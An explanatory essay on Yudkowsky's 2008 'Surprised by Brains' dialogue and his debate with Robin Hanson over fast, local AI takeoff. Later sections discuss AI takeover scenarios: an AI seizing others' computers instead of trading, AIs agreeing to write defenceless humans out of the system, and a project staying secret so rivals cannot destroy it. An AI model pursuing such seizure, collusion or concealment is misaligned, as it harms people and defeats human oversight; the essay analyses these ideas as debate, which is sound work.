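# "Surprised by Brains": Yudkowsky's 2008 dialogue about evolution, brains and sudden AI takeoff

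## The 2008 dialogue and the debate it belonged to

*Surprised by Brains* is a short dialogue that Eliezer Yudkowsky posted on the blog Overcoming Bias on 23 November 2008. Two imaginary observers, who have watched the whole history of the universe but never encountered a mind, argue over whether human brains could soon design things faster than evolution does. The doubter's view fits experience and common sense but turns out to be wrong by an enormous margin. Even the other observer's wildest guesses fall far short of what people went on to do.

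Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the dialogue during an argument about artificial intelligence with Robin D. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Hanson had spent nine years as a research programmer and pioneered prediction markets, in which people trade bets on future events. Yudkowsky is a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and was one of the first researchers in AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems goals that people can live with. The two shared the blog. Five years later, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collected the posts as an e-book, with the dialogue as chapter 18. The exchange still has "a kind of iconic status" among transhumanists, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

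### What they disagreed about

They agreed on a good deal. Both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and both expected its impact to be close to unprecedented. They split over takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Yudkowsky took seriously the prospect of a "foom", the debaters' word for a very fast takeoff, in which one AI improves itself far past everyone else in a short time. On 18 November Hanson put rough numbers on the gap. He gave less than 1% to the chance that a single hand-coded AI would jump without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he reckoned that Yudkowsky gave it more than 10%. ("Hand-coded" matters here, because Hanson thought that software copies of scanned human brains would probably come first.)

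Hanson also summarized the case for foom as he understood it. A machine can rewrite its own source code, while people mostly change their minds only by thinking new thoughts. A mind that works on improving itself gets better at that work as it gets smarter, so its growth speeds up. If the advantage in growth rate is large enough, one computer could go in a few days from below human intelligence to being able to take over the world. Yudkowsky argued from history instead. He proposed fitting a curve to how well evolution and people have turned effort into good designs, then feeding the output back in as effort. The curve then either stays flat or shoots up. He credited the underlying idea to I. J. Good, who called it an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI makes better AI, which makes better AI again.

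Hanson had opened the debate on 12 November with an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the main improvements to itself, and plans to then suddenly expand and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this would work. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who led a skilled team on a similar plan in the 1960s. When Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, his team had not come close to displacing anybody. In reply, Yudkowsky suggested first finding out whether he and Hanson disagreed about the past, and he started with the Big Bang.

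His history relies on the idea of an optimisation process, which is anything that finds rare, well-functioning designs among many possible ones. Its search space is the set of all designs it could try. Car parts assembled at random would almost never roll, let alone drive, so working cars are a very small fraction of a very large search space, yet engineers produce them every day. Natural selection produces comparably rare designs, such as cats, without an engineer. On Yudkowsky's account, star formation is not an optimisation process, because a star that burns longer or brighter has no effect on what the next star will be like, so improvements don't accumulate.

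Accumulation began with the first replicator, a molecule that copies itself. In "The First World Takeover", his post of 19 November, Yudkowsky supposed that such a molecule had one chance in 10³⁰ of forming by accident and that it then made ten billion copies of itself. That would raise the chance of encountering the pattern to one in 10²⁰. The mistakes in copying mattered more to him than the copies, because some faulty copies were better at copying themselves than the original, and their own faulty copies improved on them in turn. The process had become a search that kept its gains. The same post contains a first sketch of the dialogue, in which a bodiless spirit who has watched the universe up to that point can just about accept a self-copying molecule but would think the idea of a squirrel insane.

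"Life's Story Continues", posted on 21 November, carried the history through cells, DNA, sex and many-celled animals, and ended with a promise that the age of brains would come next. Hanson was getting impatient, and under another post from that day he told Yudkowsky that they could not debate much more until Yudkowsky made his key argument directly. Two days later Yudkowsky posted the sequel, "Surprised by Brains", as a dialogue between two fictional characters.

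### The dialogue

The two speakers, Believer and Skeptic, have never seen an intelligence ("including, somehow, themselves"), but they have seen everything else in the universe so far. They are looking at hominids who have recently acquired language. Believer points out that evolution has needed hundreds of thousands of years to produce each new complex adaptation, and predicts that many brains, building on one another's work, will do much better.

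Skeptic generously asks whether that means a speed advantage of about 50%, in which case brains would take the lead in another eight billion years, after the Sun has swollen up. The figure seems to come from a real calculation, since life has had a head start of about four billion years and something 50% faster would need eight billion to catch up. Believer answers, "Thirty percent?", which looks like a slip that nobody corrected for the book, and then gives the real figure as three orders of magnitude, or a factor of a thousand. An adaptation that takes evolution 300,000 years would take brains 300. By Skeptic's method, brains would overtake the whole history of life in about four million years.

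Skeptic first objects that there is no evidence for any of this. Animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything of the kind, and Skeptic doesn't see why some low-bandwidth noises from the vocal cords should change that. Believer answers that the lack of precedent is the whole point, and that the first replicator is in any case a precedent for an unprecedented event. Skeptic makes good use of this example, arguing that replicators have supplied many examples of optimisation, all of them slow, so there is no reason to expect a second optimiser to be different. Believer replies that natural selection started by accident, whereas brains are the product of a long process of selection and ought to be far more sophisticated.

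That is a weak answer. Yudkowsky had published a stronger one that June, in an essay that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint as chapter 11. What a cat learns is lost when it dies, and a beaver can build a dam but could never work out how to build a hive. Animal brains could neither pass on their results nor turn to new kinds of problem, and language changes at least the first of these. These limits would explain the hundreds of millions of quiet years. Believer only mentions "cumulative optimization" and then says "FOOM".

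Skeptic then points out that evolution has produced the dividing cell, while hominids have produced hand axes. Skeptic suggests that brains may be good for chipping stone quickly but unable to scale up to detailed work, and that even if they can, there must be a law of diminishing returns. Believer has some evidence against diminishing returns. Brains have kept getting larger, which suggests that extra brain was still worth having, and in hominids the benefit may even have been rising. Skeptic attributes this growth to sexual selection. Big brains might have spread because mates liked them, as with a peacock's tail, and then their growth would be little evidence of their usefulness. Believer never addresses this, which is one of several points where Skeptic has the stronger argument.

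Skeptic lets Believer recover by trying to finish the argument with a reductio. If brains are so wonderful, Skeptic asks, why shouldn't one as big as a planet produce an intricate new mechanism within a day? Believer objects that this is a straw man but, when pressed for a probability, thinks it over and says ten percent. Skeptic chokes and points out that a millennium has 365,242 days. Believer answers that a day has 86,400 seconds, and that a brain can see a fly, target it and eat it in one second. Skeptic replies that chemical reactions in cells take nanoseconds.

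Skeptic next objects that cells build things with ribosomes, the molecular machines that assemble proteins, and brains have no access to them. However clever hominids become, Skeptic says, they will run around on the plains in highly optimised patterns until they fall over. Believer replies that the first replicator had no ribosomes either, and that brains need only some way of making things. Believer's only account of how they will find one is "They'll think of a way." Skeptic calls this treating brains as magic fairy dust, which is a fair complaint about the argument, since Believer has named no mechanism. Believer can only reply that the first replicator would have looked like fairy dust too, and that the common sense Skeptic relies on would have given a negligible probability to what that replicator led to. People did eventually find ways to make things, starting with their hands and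 fire.

### How wrong Believer is

When challenged on whether this is a good way to get predictions right, Believer gives a short speech about courage and being willing to sound silly. Believer then predicts that in a billion years, once brains have evolved further, they may need only ten years to design a working machine of a thousand parts.

The joke depends on the reader knowing how much an engineer can do in a decade. Yudkowsky's June essay says that human programmers can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in a single afternoon. If ten times as many parts make the job a hundred times as long, a thousand-part machine takes a hundred afternoons, and the decade Believer allowed has more than 3,600. An ordinary programmer can do in a day what Believer expected of the planet-sized brain, to which Believer gave one chance in ten. The original factor of a thousand was also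 far too low, because 300,000 years contain about a hundred million afternoons. This last comparison is loose, since a computer program and an eye are not obviously the same sort of thing, but the forecast would still be far too low if the comparison were off by a factor of a thousand.

Believer's dates are less accurate than the speeds. The actual time was a very small fraction of the billion years, and the brains that did the work evolved little during it. Later, Believer guesses that as little as a million years might separate the hominids' first lasting digital records, their equivalent of DNA, from machines as complicated as cells, but writing is only about five thousand years old.

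### "Abstraction"

Skeptic's best question, asked after the speech, is how a brain could possibly evaluate a mutation faster than evolution does. Evolution has to try a mutation in the world over and over to find out how good it is, and a change in the environment can undo the result. Believer first answers that brains are complicated and hard to understand, which Skeptic calls a ridiculous excuse. Believer then names abstraction when Skeptic asks for just one factor.

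Believer explains this badly, presumably on purpose, and Skeptic asks whether the power works by clairvoyance and whether it comes from a potion or an amulet. But the idea is sound, because a brain can use the value of one tested design to infer something about untested ones. Kaj Sotala's summary of the debate, chapter 61 of the e-book, describes a search space of cars in which a fifty-ton truck lies close to a forty-nine-ton truck and far from a sports car. Somebody who wants a fast car and has driven the fifty-ton truck can rule out the forty-nine-ton one without building it.

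A made-up example shows how much work this can save. A machine with ten parts, each of which comes in ten versions, has ten billion possible designs. If the designer knows that each part helps or hurts independently of the others, she can test one machine and then swap in the nine other versions of each part, one at a time. After those 91 tests, she can identify the best of the ten billion designs. Believer calls such a search space "compressible". Natural selection does not try all ten billion either, because it starts from whatever already works and tries small changes. But it has to grow every variant as a living body, and it cannot infer that the parts are independent.

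The saving exists only where there is some regularity to find. If every part changed the effect of every other part in its own arbitrary way, the 91 tests would be nearly useless. One reader made a version of this objection under the post, arguing that the space of everything computers could do is not compressible as a whole, though regions of it are, and asking why a self-improving AI should find its search easy. Another reader replied that human programmers face the same space and get along by staying inside the regions where their languages and methods work. The first reader answered, reasonably for 2008, that minds might lie outside those regions, which would explain why nobody had yet built one.

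### Why not the chimpanzees?

Believer, losing patience, announces that genes are becoming obsolete and that hominids alone will carry the burden of destiny. Skeptic replies that hominids would die within a week without plants to eat, and that no species ever carries anything by itself. Skeptic is right, and humans depend on plants as much as ever, but this has no bearing on who does the designing, because plants contribute no ideas.

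Chimpanzees are a harder case because they split from the hominid line only a few million years ago and share, by Skeptic's figure, 95% of the genome, so nearly all the selection that shaped hominid brains also shaped theirs. Skeptic concludes that they should be 95% as good at trading ideas. Even if they were worse at everything, David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage would apply, since two parties can both gain from trade when one is worse at every task, provided that each concentrates on what it does relatively well. Believer answers that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would take more effort than anything the chimpanzee could give back would be worth. This is a fair reply, because Ricardo's law does assume that trading takes little enough effort to be worthwhile, but it takes for granted the gap that Skeptic is asking about.

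Skeptic also argues that brains are nowhere near building cells, and that before they get there, other species will have evolved too; chimpanzees, for example, will have learned to talk. Believer replies that ideas will accumulate, not brains. If that is right, the hominids' lead can grow as fast as they can talk, much faster than chimpanzees can evolve to catch up. This doesn't explain why chimpanzees weren't already accumulating ideas, and Skeptic repeats that whatever hominids can do, chimpanzees will do 95% as well.

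Believer suggests that the returns on brain complexity may be discontinuous, so that a little more brain brings a great deal more ability. Asked why, Believer says "Good question", and, asked whether it has a good answer, offers several possible ones:

- Learning might earn compound interest while an animal is growing up, so that a slightly better learner reaches adulthood a long way ahead.
- Slightly stronger powers of abstraction might allow much longer leaps through the search space.
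- A brain might become powerful enough to control itself, which would set up a feedback loop.
- Thinking might have a threshold built into it, so that one missing gear makes the difference between walking and flying.
- The hominids might have started down a steep slope of genetic changes, each of which made the next one pay, while the chimpanzees had not yet taken the first step.

Or all of these might be true and multiply together. None of them would then have to be large, since five separate threefold advantages give a factor of 243. Believer does not choose between these possibilities and admits that the question is hard to untangle. Skeptic finds it all hard to believe. Believer sometimes does too, but says that "in a mere ten or twenty million years we won't have a choice".

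## What Yudkowsky claimed for the parable

A reader commenting on *Surprised by Brains* asked how the dialogue was more than a surface analogy, an argument that two things alike in some ways must be alike in another. The question was awkward because Yudkowsky had himself criticised such arguments. He agreed: "It is. If it proved anything, the debate would have just ended."

Another reader asked whether the effect of humans on other species could help in judging what a fast-improving AI would do to humans. Yudkowsky answered that AIs are not like humans and that their arrival won't be like the arrival of human intelligence. He said the main point of the analogy was to avoid absurdity bias, the habit of judging a prediction false because it sounds strange. He wanted readers to appreciate how surprising intelligence and the first replicator would have seemed without hindsight. He added that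 he picked his analogies very carefully, "using knowledge not itself contained in the analogy". If so, the support for his forecast has to come from that other knowledge.

Most things that sound absurd are false, so a reader can't stop using absurdity as a guide. *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, another essay on Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a man who hears about evolution and refuses to think any further because monkeys obviously can't turn into humans. He is making a mistake, but nobody has time to examine every strange claim fully. The essay quotes Yudkowsky, who accepts that the rule of thumb is useful and lists circumstances in which it becomes a bias. The dialogue reminds readers that the rule has failed badly before, but they still have to work out whether self-improving AI is another such case.

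### Possibility and probability

One commenter called the dialogue "a brilliant parable on behalf of possibility" and said that it made radical, even unbelievable change look possible but had no bearing on how probable such change was. This seriously limits its force against Hanson, who had already granted the possibility. Nothing in the dialogue helps readers choose between Hanson's estimate of under 1% and the higher one he attributed to Yudkowsky.

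As a made-up illustration of the parable, suppose an observer applies the rule "nothing unprecedented will happen" once every million years for four billion years. The rule fails about twice in 4,000 uses, for the first replicator and for human brains, so it is right 99.95% of the time. An observer who counted only correct forecasts would rate it highly, even though the two failures matter more than all the successes together, because all of life and human history followed from them.

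This supports Yudkowsky's narrow claim that a rule with an excellent record can still be a bad one to rely on if its rare failures are large enough, and that we shouldn't put something's probability at zero just because it has never happened before. But the example gives no reason to think that a third failure is due. Two failures in 4,000 million-year periods is a rate of one in 2,000 per period, or about one in 20 million per century, which is far below even Hanson's figure. The rate also depends on which events are counted, and adding the first cells or the first animals would change it.

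Nobody would use one in 20 million for AI, because people are trying to build it. Another commenter made a similar point about Believer, whose sense that something is about to happen depends heavily on the hominids already being there. If the two observers had met at some random earlier time, the date would have been much harder to guess. So Believer's forecast is only as good as the belief about what brains with language can do, because it comes from that belief rather than from the record of past surprises.

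### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky and Hanson had been arguing for years about the outside view, which means predicting from how similar cases turned out and ignoring the details of the present one. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a mailing-list exchange, Yudkowsky (2005) held that this method needs past cases so alike that they are practically repeated draws from one source, and that no such cases exist for the arrival of AI. He distinguished this method from drawing analogies to the past, which he said people tend to choose after deciding "what the results ought to be". Hanson replied that the article they were discussing did not require past cases to be so alike. Yudkowsky's warning about analogies also applies to the dialogue he wrote three years later.

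He returned to the subject in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), a post that links to the dialogue. The outside view does work for some things. Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline finished one day before it. When researchers asked about earlier essays, the students correctly recalled finishing those one day before the deadline too. They would have made better predictions by relying only on what happened last time.

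Yudkowsky objected to forecasting the effects of AI by grouping it with past events. Hanson had listed four earlier jumps in growth (animal brains, humans, farming and industry) and extrapolated to an economy that doubles every week or two. Another blogger had grouped the intelligence explosion with beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which, by his count, had come true. Yudkowsky argued that he could just as well group it with the origin of life and the change from evolution's designs to human ones, where anybody who expected things to go on much as before ended up looking "pathetically overconservative". He called this exchange of rival comparisons "reference class tennis". In his view, if one AI shot ahead of everyone, people would say afterwards that it had been like the origin of life, and if the whole economy sped up together, they would say it had been like farming.

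Yudkowsky preferred to drop the analogies and reason about causes, even if that yielded only weak and vague predictions. Hanson protested in the comments that he had spent more time than most on Yudkowsky's arguments and was hardly trying to halt the conversation. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson usually didn't, but said that this post had. He also proposed listing the past events without their labels to test how much they still implied about the future one. He thought that farming would then imply very little about self-improving AI. That is true, but his own examples do no better, since nothing about computers follows from a molecule copying itself or some apes beginning to talk.

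Hanson's more important reply was that reasoning about causes also relies on abstractions, in this case "intelligence" and "self-improving". He wanted to know what details these abstractions left out and how well they had worked for people who used them before. Yudkowsky needed to explain why a mind would suddenly get far ahead of others, and he had begun to do so in 2008.

### Cascades and the Chicago reactor

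In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), published the day after the dialogue, Yudkowsky offered an answer to Skeptic's question about chimpanzees. He argued that in the hominid line, one improvement opened the way to another. Apes that could model one another's minds might come to model their own, which might make language possible. Language would lead to politics, which would favor those who outwitted their rivals, and mates might then come to prefer wit. He ends the list with "or something", because fossils don't show clearly what happened in what order. On this account, natural selection need not have sped up at any point. Each step happened to lead to another good one, and so our ancestors "fell up the stairs".

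This account is more definite than Believer's list of possible reasons. It also suggests an answer to Skeptic's point about sexual selection, because a taste for clever mates could be one of the steps rather than a rival explanation of big brains. But Yudkowsky calls it an unoriginal guess about a question on which, as far as he knows, nobody can speak with authority. He had only one case to go on and thought it very difficult to predict what would cascade, so the idea is better at explaining a jump afterwards than at forecasting one.

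He read later history the same way. Farming may have made humans a hundred times more numerous, but he doubted that it produced a hundred times as much useful thinking. He was more interested in how farming led to regular trade, which led to records of debt and then to writing. Farm surpluses also fed specialists, and he suspected that one person who thinks about a subject for a lifetime gets further than a hundred farmers who think about it occasionally.

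A cycle is more regular than a cascade because a process's output becomes its input. Yudkowsky's example is the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi's team built from layers of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. The reaction depends on *k*, the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. Below 1, every chain of fissions eventually dies out, and above 1 the neutrons multiply. Fermi calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers.

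On 2 December 1942, with 57 layers in place, the team began to pull out the last neutron-absorbing rod a little at a time. The count rose and then levelled off, as Fermi had predicted. At 3:25 p.m. he ordered the rod out by another foot and announced that this time the count would keep climbing. He let it run for 28 minutes with *k* at 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

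After *n* rounds of fission, the number of neutrons has changed by a factor of *kⁿ*. When *k* is 1.0006, the number doubles in about 1,155 rounds, so each round must have lasted about a tenth of a second on average. When *k* is 0.9994, the number halves in the same number of rounds. Over 28 minutes, the neutrons increase by a factor of about 16,000 at 1.0006 and decrease by about the same factor at 0.9994. Anyone who expected 57 layers to behave much like 56 would have been dangerously wrong.

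Yudkowsky nevertheless calls the reactor an "inexact analogy" for self-improving AI. One fission is much like another, so the same step repeats thousands of times at a rate Fermi could calculate. But an AI can't keep applying the same improvement to the same line of code, so each improvement has to be a new discovery, and discoveries have no common unit. Yudkowsky still thought that if improvements set off further improvements regularly enough, one could look at the process as a whole and ask what the AI's average *k* was.

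But this *k* could change as the AI improved. As a made-up example, suppose 100 improvements lead to 150 more, but *k* then falls by a tenth each round because the easy ones are found first. The next rounds produce about 203, 246 and 269 improvements, and after that the number shrinks. The AI would get a good deal better without any foom. If greater intelligence made new discoveries easier faster than the remaining ones got harder, *k* would rise instead. The reactor analogy doesn't show which of these would happen.

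Two days later Yudkowsky applied the idea to Douglas Engelbart, Hanson's example of a man with tools for improving tools. Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint the post. A word processor saves a writer some typing but does none of the thinking. Someone hoping to become 20% more productive might gain only 2%, and even less would go into making better computers, so *k* was far below 1. Yudkowsky compared this to a compiler (a program that translates code for a machine to run) that speeds itself up once and gains nothing from a second try. He thought an AI would be different if it could automate the thinking.

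He also distinguished insight, meaning knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as Newton's calculus did. Evolution's nearest equivalent may be the ribosome, which can build far more kinds of protein than organisms needed when it first evolved. One insight can lead to another, but insights don't quite form a cycle, because nobody can repeat Newton's step to get a calculus twice as powerful. Yudkowsky expected abrupt changes in an AI's growth when it became able to do AI theory itself.

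A commenter objected that Hanson would not dispute anything in the reactor story, and that it even supported his side. Fermi used a model to predict when something big would happen, and the commenter thought Hanson was the one with a model in this debate. Yudkowsky was more like someone warning Fermi that a surprise at layer 32 might upset all his calculations. Others replied that Hanson had only drawn a rough line through a few historical events, which is nothing like a theory of fission. But one of them admitted that Yudkowsky hadn't produced a model that would give numbers either. The reactor therefore shows how a small difference can matter enormously, but it gives no way to tell whether an AI would fall above or below 1.

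Yudkowsky kept using the example of Chicago Pile-1. In a later discussion of takeoff, he agreed that an almost critical pile had existed before the critical one, but only "one hour earlier", so gradual progress need not give much warning. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Nate Soares, is more about safety margins. It argues that if some unknown effect had pushed *k* from 1.0006 to 1.02 before anyone could react, Chicago would now have an exclusion zone. At 1.02, the number of neutrons doubles every 35 rounds.

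### The 2025 retelling

In October 2025 Yudkowsky returned to his 2008 argument in a dialogue of about 23,000 words between two robots, Klurl and Trapaucius. Trapaucius once seeded a planet with a simple replicator. On his last visit, 20,000 years ago, he found creatures he calls fleshlings hunting there with bows and arrows. Klurl wants to go back at once in case they have become dangerous, and on the way the two argue about whether fleshlings could have nuclear weapons by now.

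Trapaucius finds the idea absurd. The fleshlings needed a million years to get from fire to bows and arrows, and 20,000 years is a fiftieth of that. He says that at some point one ought to draw straight lines through the data. He also objects that making a bomb means separating uranium in a centrifuge, and no fleshling is strong enough to turn one fast enough by hand. The knowledge required is a trillion tokens (roughly, fragments of words), and a fleshling dies after about a billion. A thousand of them might know enough between them, but Trapaucius can't see how they would work together if none of them understood the whole project.

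Klurl has much better replies than Believer's "They'll think of a way." He says fleshlings could burn fuel for power, and each worker would need to understand only the work of immediate neighbours. Markets could fit the pieces together without anyone planning the whole. But Klurl also suggests that the recent ornaments on the fleshlings' tools may mean they have crossed some threshold, and Trapaucius replies well that slow and steady progress always produces some new sign.

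Trapaucius then reveals that fleshling brains run ten million times slower than robot ones. Klurl calculates that 20,000 years still leaves time for about 60 trillion sequential steps of thought, which he thinks is more than enough to work out nuclear weapons from nothing. But at that rate, about 100 steps a second, the fleshlings had already had more than 3,000 trillion steps between fire and bows and arrows, fifty times as many, and had achieved much less with them. Trapaucius objects that they use their steps inefficiently, and Klurl answers that they may have improved since. Klurl can therefore answer the objection that fleshlings think too slowly, but the forecast still depends on their having crossed a threshold.

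### The advantage of hindsight

One reader objected to the parable's whole form because everyone reading it knows that humans did build nuclear weapons. The reader argued that an author can take any cautious argument, find a case where it failed, and write a story in which one character makes the argument and another scoffs, so that scoffing seems right. The same method could discredit any rule of thumb, since every one has failed somewhere. The reader added a parody in which one character worries that a random number will come out as 8,888,888,888. The other gives silly reasons why it won't, and then it does.

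Another reader defended the story, replying that Klurl makes no such exact prediction. He says only that nobody can rule the weapons out, and Trapaucius had ruled them out. The objector answered that Klurl goes further than that by treating the danger as real and urgent. The defender also argued that a known outcome doesn't make a story unfair if the outcome is typical. It is fair to tell a story about a man who takes a woodworking class and then builds a table, but not one about a man who prays and wins the lottery. By that standard, the robots' story is fair if creatures with bows and arrows usually go on to build bombs, but we know of only one planet where that has happened.

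The objection is at least as strong against the 2008 dialogue, because Yudkowsky chose Skeptic's doubts knowing how things had turned out. Believer could have given the same speech about courage when some earlier, bigger-brained animal appeared and been wrong, and could have kept making that mistake for hundreds of millions of years. Skeptic would also have been right if the dialogue had been set in Engelbart's laboratory in the 1960s, with Believer predicting that tools for improving tools would soon leave every other company behind.

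The defence of Klurl covers only part of what Believer says. When Skeptic wants to wait a hundred million years before worrying about brains, Believer only has to answer that something might happen sooner. But Believer also makes definite forecasts. The outcome shows that Skeptic was too confident, but not that Believer had good reasons for those forecasts, especially since the ones about speed were much too low. Hanson didn't make quite the same mistake as Skeptic, because he left a small chance of foom and had a particular reason for keeping it small.

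## Hanson's reply: useful ideas spread among humans

Hanson replied in a comment under *Surprised by Brains* that useful genes hardly ever cross from one species to another, so once early humans had stumbled on some key change to their brains, chimpanzees had no way to get it. The change could spread only as humans spread. Later innovations have also spread by imitation and talk. Differences of language, culture and technical standards often slow this leakage of information, but Hanson thought it had still limited how far ahead the first people with an innovation could get. He asked what barrier would prevent such leakage next time.

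Hanson conceded most of what Yudkowsky argues for in the dialogue. He accepted that human brains had brought a sudden speed-up, and he expected machine intelligence to bring another. But he denied that it would be a local takeoff, in which one project or AI pulls far ahead of the rest of the world. He expected the whole economy to speed up together, and whoever started the speed-up to do well but not take over. Believer's examples of absurdly fast change therefore don't count against Hanson's position, which is about who gets the gains.

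### What decides the size of a lead

Hanson had prepared this answer a week earlier in "Friendliness Factors", which he and Yudkowsky reprint as chapter 4. He imagined several firms competing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone, and asked what decides how far the best one beats the others. He listed fifteen factors. A lead tends to be larger if past wins make the next win easier, if a valuable resource is easy to grab and defend, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It tends to be smaller if the firms need one another's products, or if rivals can learn enough about the leader's work to copy it. Shared standards help rivals understand and use what they learn.

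Hanson then applied the list to history. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every rival form on Earth, about the most unequal outcome possible. Farming and industry produced much less inequality between competitors, which he attributed mainly to information spreading more easily between them.

Yudkowsky complained that the post should have been about "Local vs. Global Takeoff", since a very powerful mind might still be a kind one. Once Hanson had reworded a sentence, Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and suggested more. The most important to him was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this and the advantage of past wins explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart's team had not. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the term and didn't see why AIs would build on past wins any better than human teams with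 tools do.

Yudkowsky also said that competitors share more when they have common values. Engelbart could happily give the mouse to fellow scientists, but AI projects with different goals have less reason to help each other. This argument bears more directly on leakage than anything he said a week later under the dialogue.

### Three jumps in growth

Hanson's confidence in leakage comes from his view of economic history. In a 2013 post he pointed out that only three of the jumps in growth on his list happened in the last few million years: humans, farming and industry. Dozens of other influences on growth had not caused one, so he concluded that such jumps are very rare. He added that each of the three had spread its gains more equally than the one before, and that all three seemed to come mainly from better ways of sharing innovations. If the next jump also comes from better sharing, it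 will be hard for one project to pull ahead of the others.

In December 2008 Hanson suggested watching for a change, over several years at some point in the next century, to growth 100 to 1,000 times faster. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years, so it would then double about every 5.5 to 55 days. He was more cautious in a later recap, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes. There he expected the transition to come sometime in the next few centuries and last about a decade. Afterwards the economy would double every few months or faster, and even doubling every three months would mean sixteenfold growth in a year.

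Three events are weak evidence for a trend, as Hanson acknowledged. Shared species could also explain the trend towards equality. Farmers and the foragers who copied them were all human, as were the first factory owners and their imitators. Humans and chimpanzees were different species, and humans kept the gains. So the forecast depends on whether AIs and people will be more like two groups of farmers or more like humans and chimpanzees.

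### Improvements that humans can't install

Yudkowsky replied that they will be more like humans and chimpanzees. He was shocked that Hanson thought ordinary ideas about productivity could cover improvements in intelligence, as though Engelbart's mouse were the same sort of thing as a larger prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in planning. He used the word "brainware" for the design of a mind itself, as opposed to the tools and knowledge it uses, and he expected an intelligence explosion to come mainly from rewriting it.

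He thought it unlikely that AIs would trade improved brainware with each other. Even if they did, a person couldn't install a better cortical algorithm or faster neurons. Any technology that made this possible would be so advanced that an AI could build a much better brain from scratch with the same resources. He added that humans can now deliberately move genes into chimpanzees, but only because they already have an enormous technological lead.

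This is a good reason to think that people would fall behind AIs but, as Hanson pointed out, not that one AI would leave the others behind. He called this second claim the key point and said everybody had been waiting for Yudkowsky to argue for it clearly. If the world contains several AIs, and perhaps copies of human brains running on computers, why wouldn't one AI's discoveries soon reach the others? And why would an unfriendly AI use them to fight when it could trade?

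Yudkowsky could not assume that competition between superintelligent AIs was unlikely, because that was the claim in dispute. One commenter was nevertheless puzzled that Hanson kept asking about several AIs. Another commenter gave a better reason for AIs to keep secrets. An AI that wants to raise Google's share price and one that wants to raise Microsoft's might agree on the best design for their successor, but they would disagree about its goals. Whoever builds the successor chooses its goals, so each AI has a reason to hide what it knows. Human firms also have strong reasons for secrecy, but Hanson argues that they usually fail to keep their secrets.

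### Trade or seizure

On Hanson's second question, a commenter pointed out that the usual argument for trade leaves out what the stronger side could gain by killing the weaker one and taking its property. Humans rarely benefit from doing this, because killing people destroys their skills, which are usually the most valuable thing they have. A computer works just as well for a new owner, so an AI might gain more by seizing all the computing time than by trading with whoever has it.

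Suppose a computer earns its owner 1 unit a day and would earn a much smarter AI 10. If the owner keeps it and trades with the AI, the AI can't get more than about 1 unit a day from the trade. If the AI seizes the computer, it gets 10. But the AI could also rent the computer for slightly more than 1, which the owner should accept, and keep almost 9 without a fight. Seizing is then better only if it costs the AI less than the rent. That may well be true if the owner is helpless, but probably not if the owner has allies.

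In his 7 December 2008 post "Wrapping Up", Hanson argued that large-scale cooperation rests on property rights and on institutions that enforce them. He thought AIs would need these institutions to keep the peace among themselves, so they wouldn't want to weaken the institutions by exterminating people. Yudkowsky thought that AIs could easily agree to write the "statue-slow, defenseless, noncontributing humans out of the system", especially if they could inspect one another's source code. Hanson answered that excluding humans while keeping the institutions intact would be far from easy.

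Yudkowsky also remarked that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't outrun each other than that AIs as a group won't outrun people. He feared a shared takeoff as well as a local one. Leakage of ideas between AIs would therefore weaken the case for foom but do little to reassure him.

### How they left it

By December 2008 Hanson thought that "the real sticking point seems to be locality", or whether one project could get far ahead of the others, and he traced it to a question about what minds are made of. He used "architecture" for a mind's most basic and least replaceable features, and "content" for the many small pieces that can be added or swapped. If AIs improve mostly by gathering content, and developers use common standards, the whole industry might grow very fast without any project getting far ahead. A local takeoff would need a series of powerful discoveries about architecture,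 each giving the AI just enough extra ability to find the next.

Hanson calculated that twenty such insights, each doubling an AI's effectiveness, would multiply it by about a million. He thought this nowhere near enough, because an AI that starts out well below one human and ends up stronger than the whole world has to improve by more than twenty orders of magnitude, which takes at least 66 doublings. Yudkowsky replied that twenty orders in a week didn't sound right to him either. He imagined some years of work to reach a critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude before the AI had nanotechnology (machinery built molecule by molecule), and more after that. Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million, so Hanson's twenty insights would be enough for the stage that Yudkowsky considered decisive.

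They also disagreed about secrecy. Yudkowsky said his argument would still hold if the foom took two years. Hanson pointed out that if others noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but is "hardly unheard-of".

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this again in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists had of theirs. Hanson said that teams in every industry try to keep secrets and fail. Yudkowsky replied that they could succeed by spending a bit more money. When Hanson asked why firms don't, Yudkowsky said that the US National Security Agency does.

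Hanson's better argument was that a team is unlikely to get far ahead when progress depends on many insights. If one team has thirty insights that its rivals lack, but they have thirty that it lacks, nobody is far ahead even before anything leaks. A single insight that matters more than all the others could put one team ahead, because that team may have it for a while before anybody else does. Hanson compared intelligence to the quality of New York, which is spread over thousands of details. Yudkowsky compared it to a car, which has a design and a function, and expected the first prototype that really worked to have a large advantage already.

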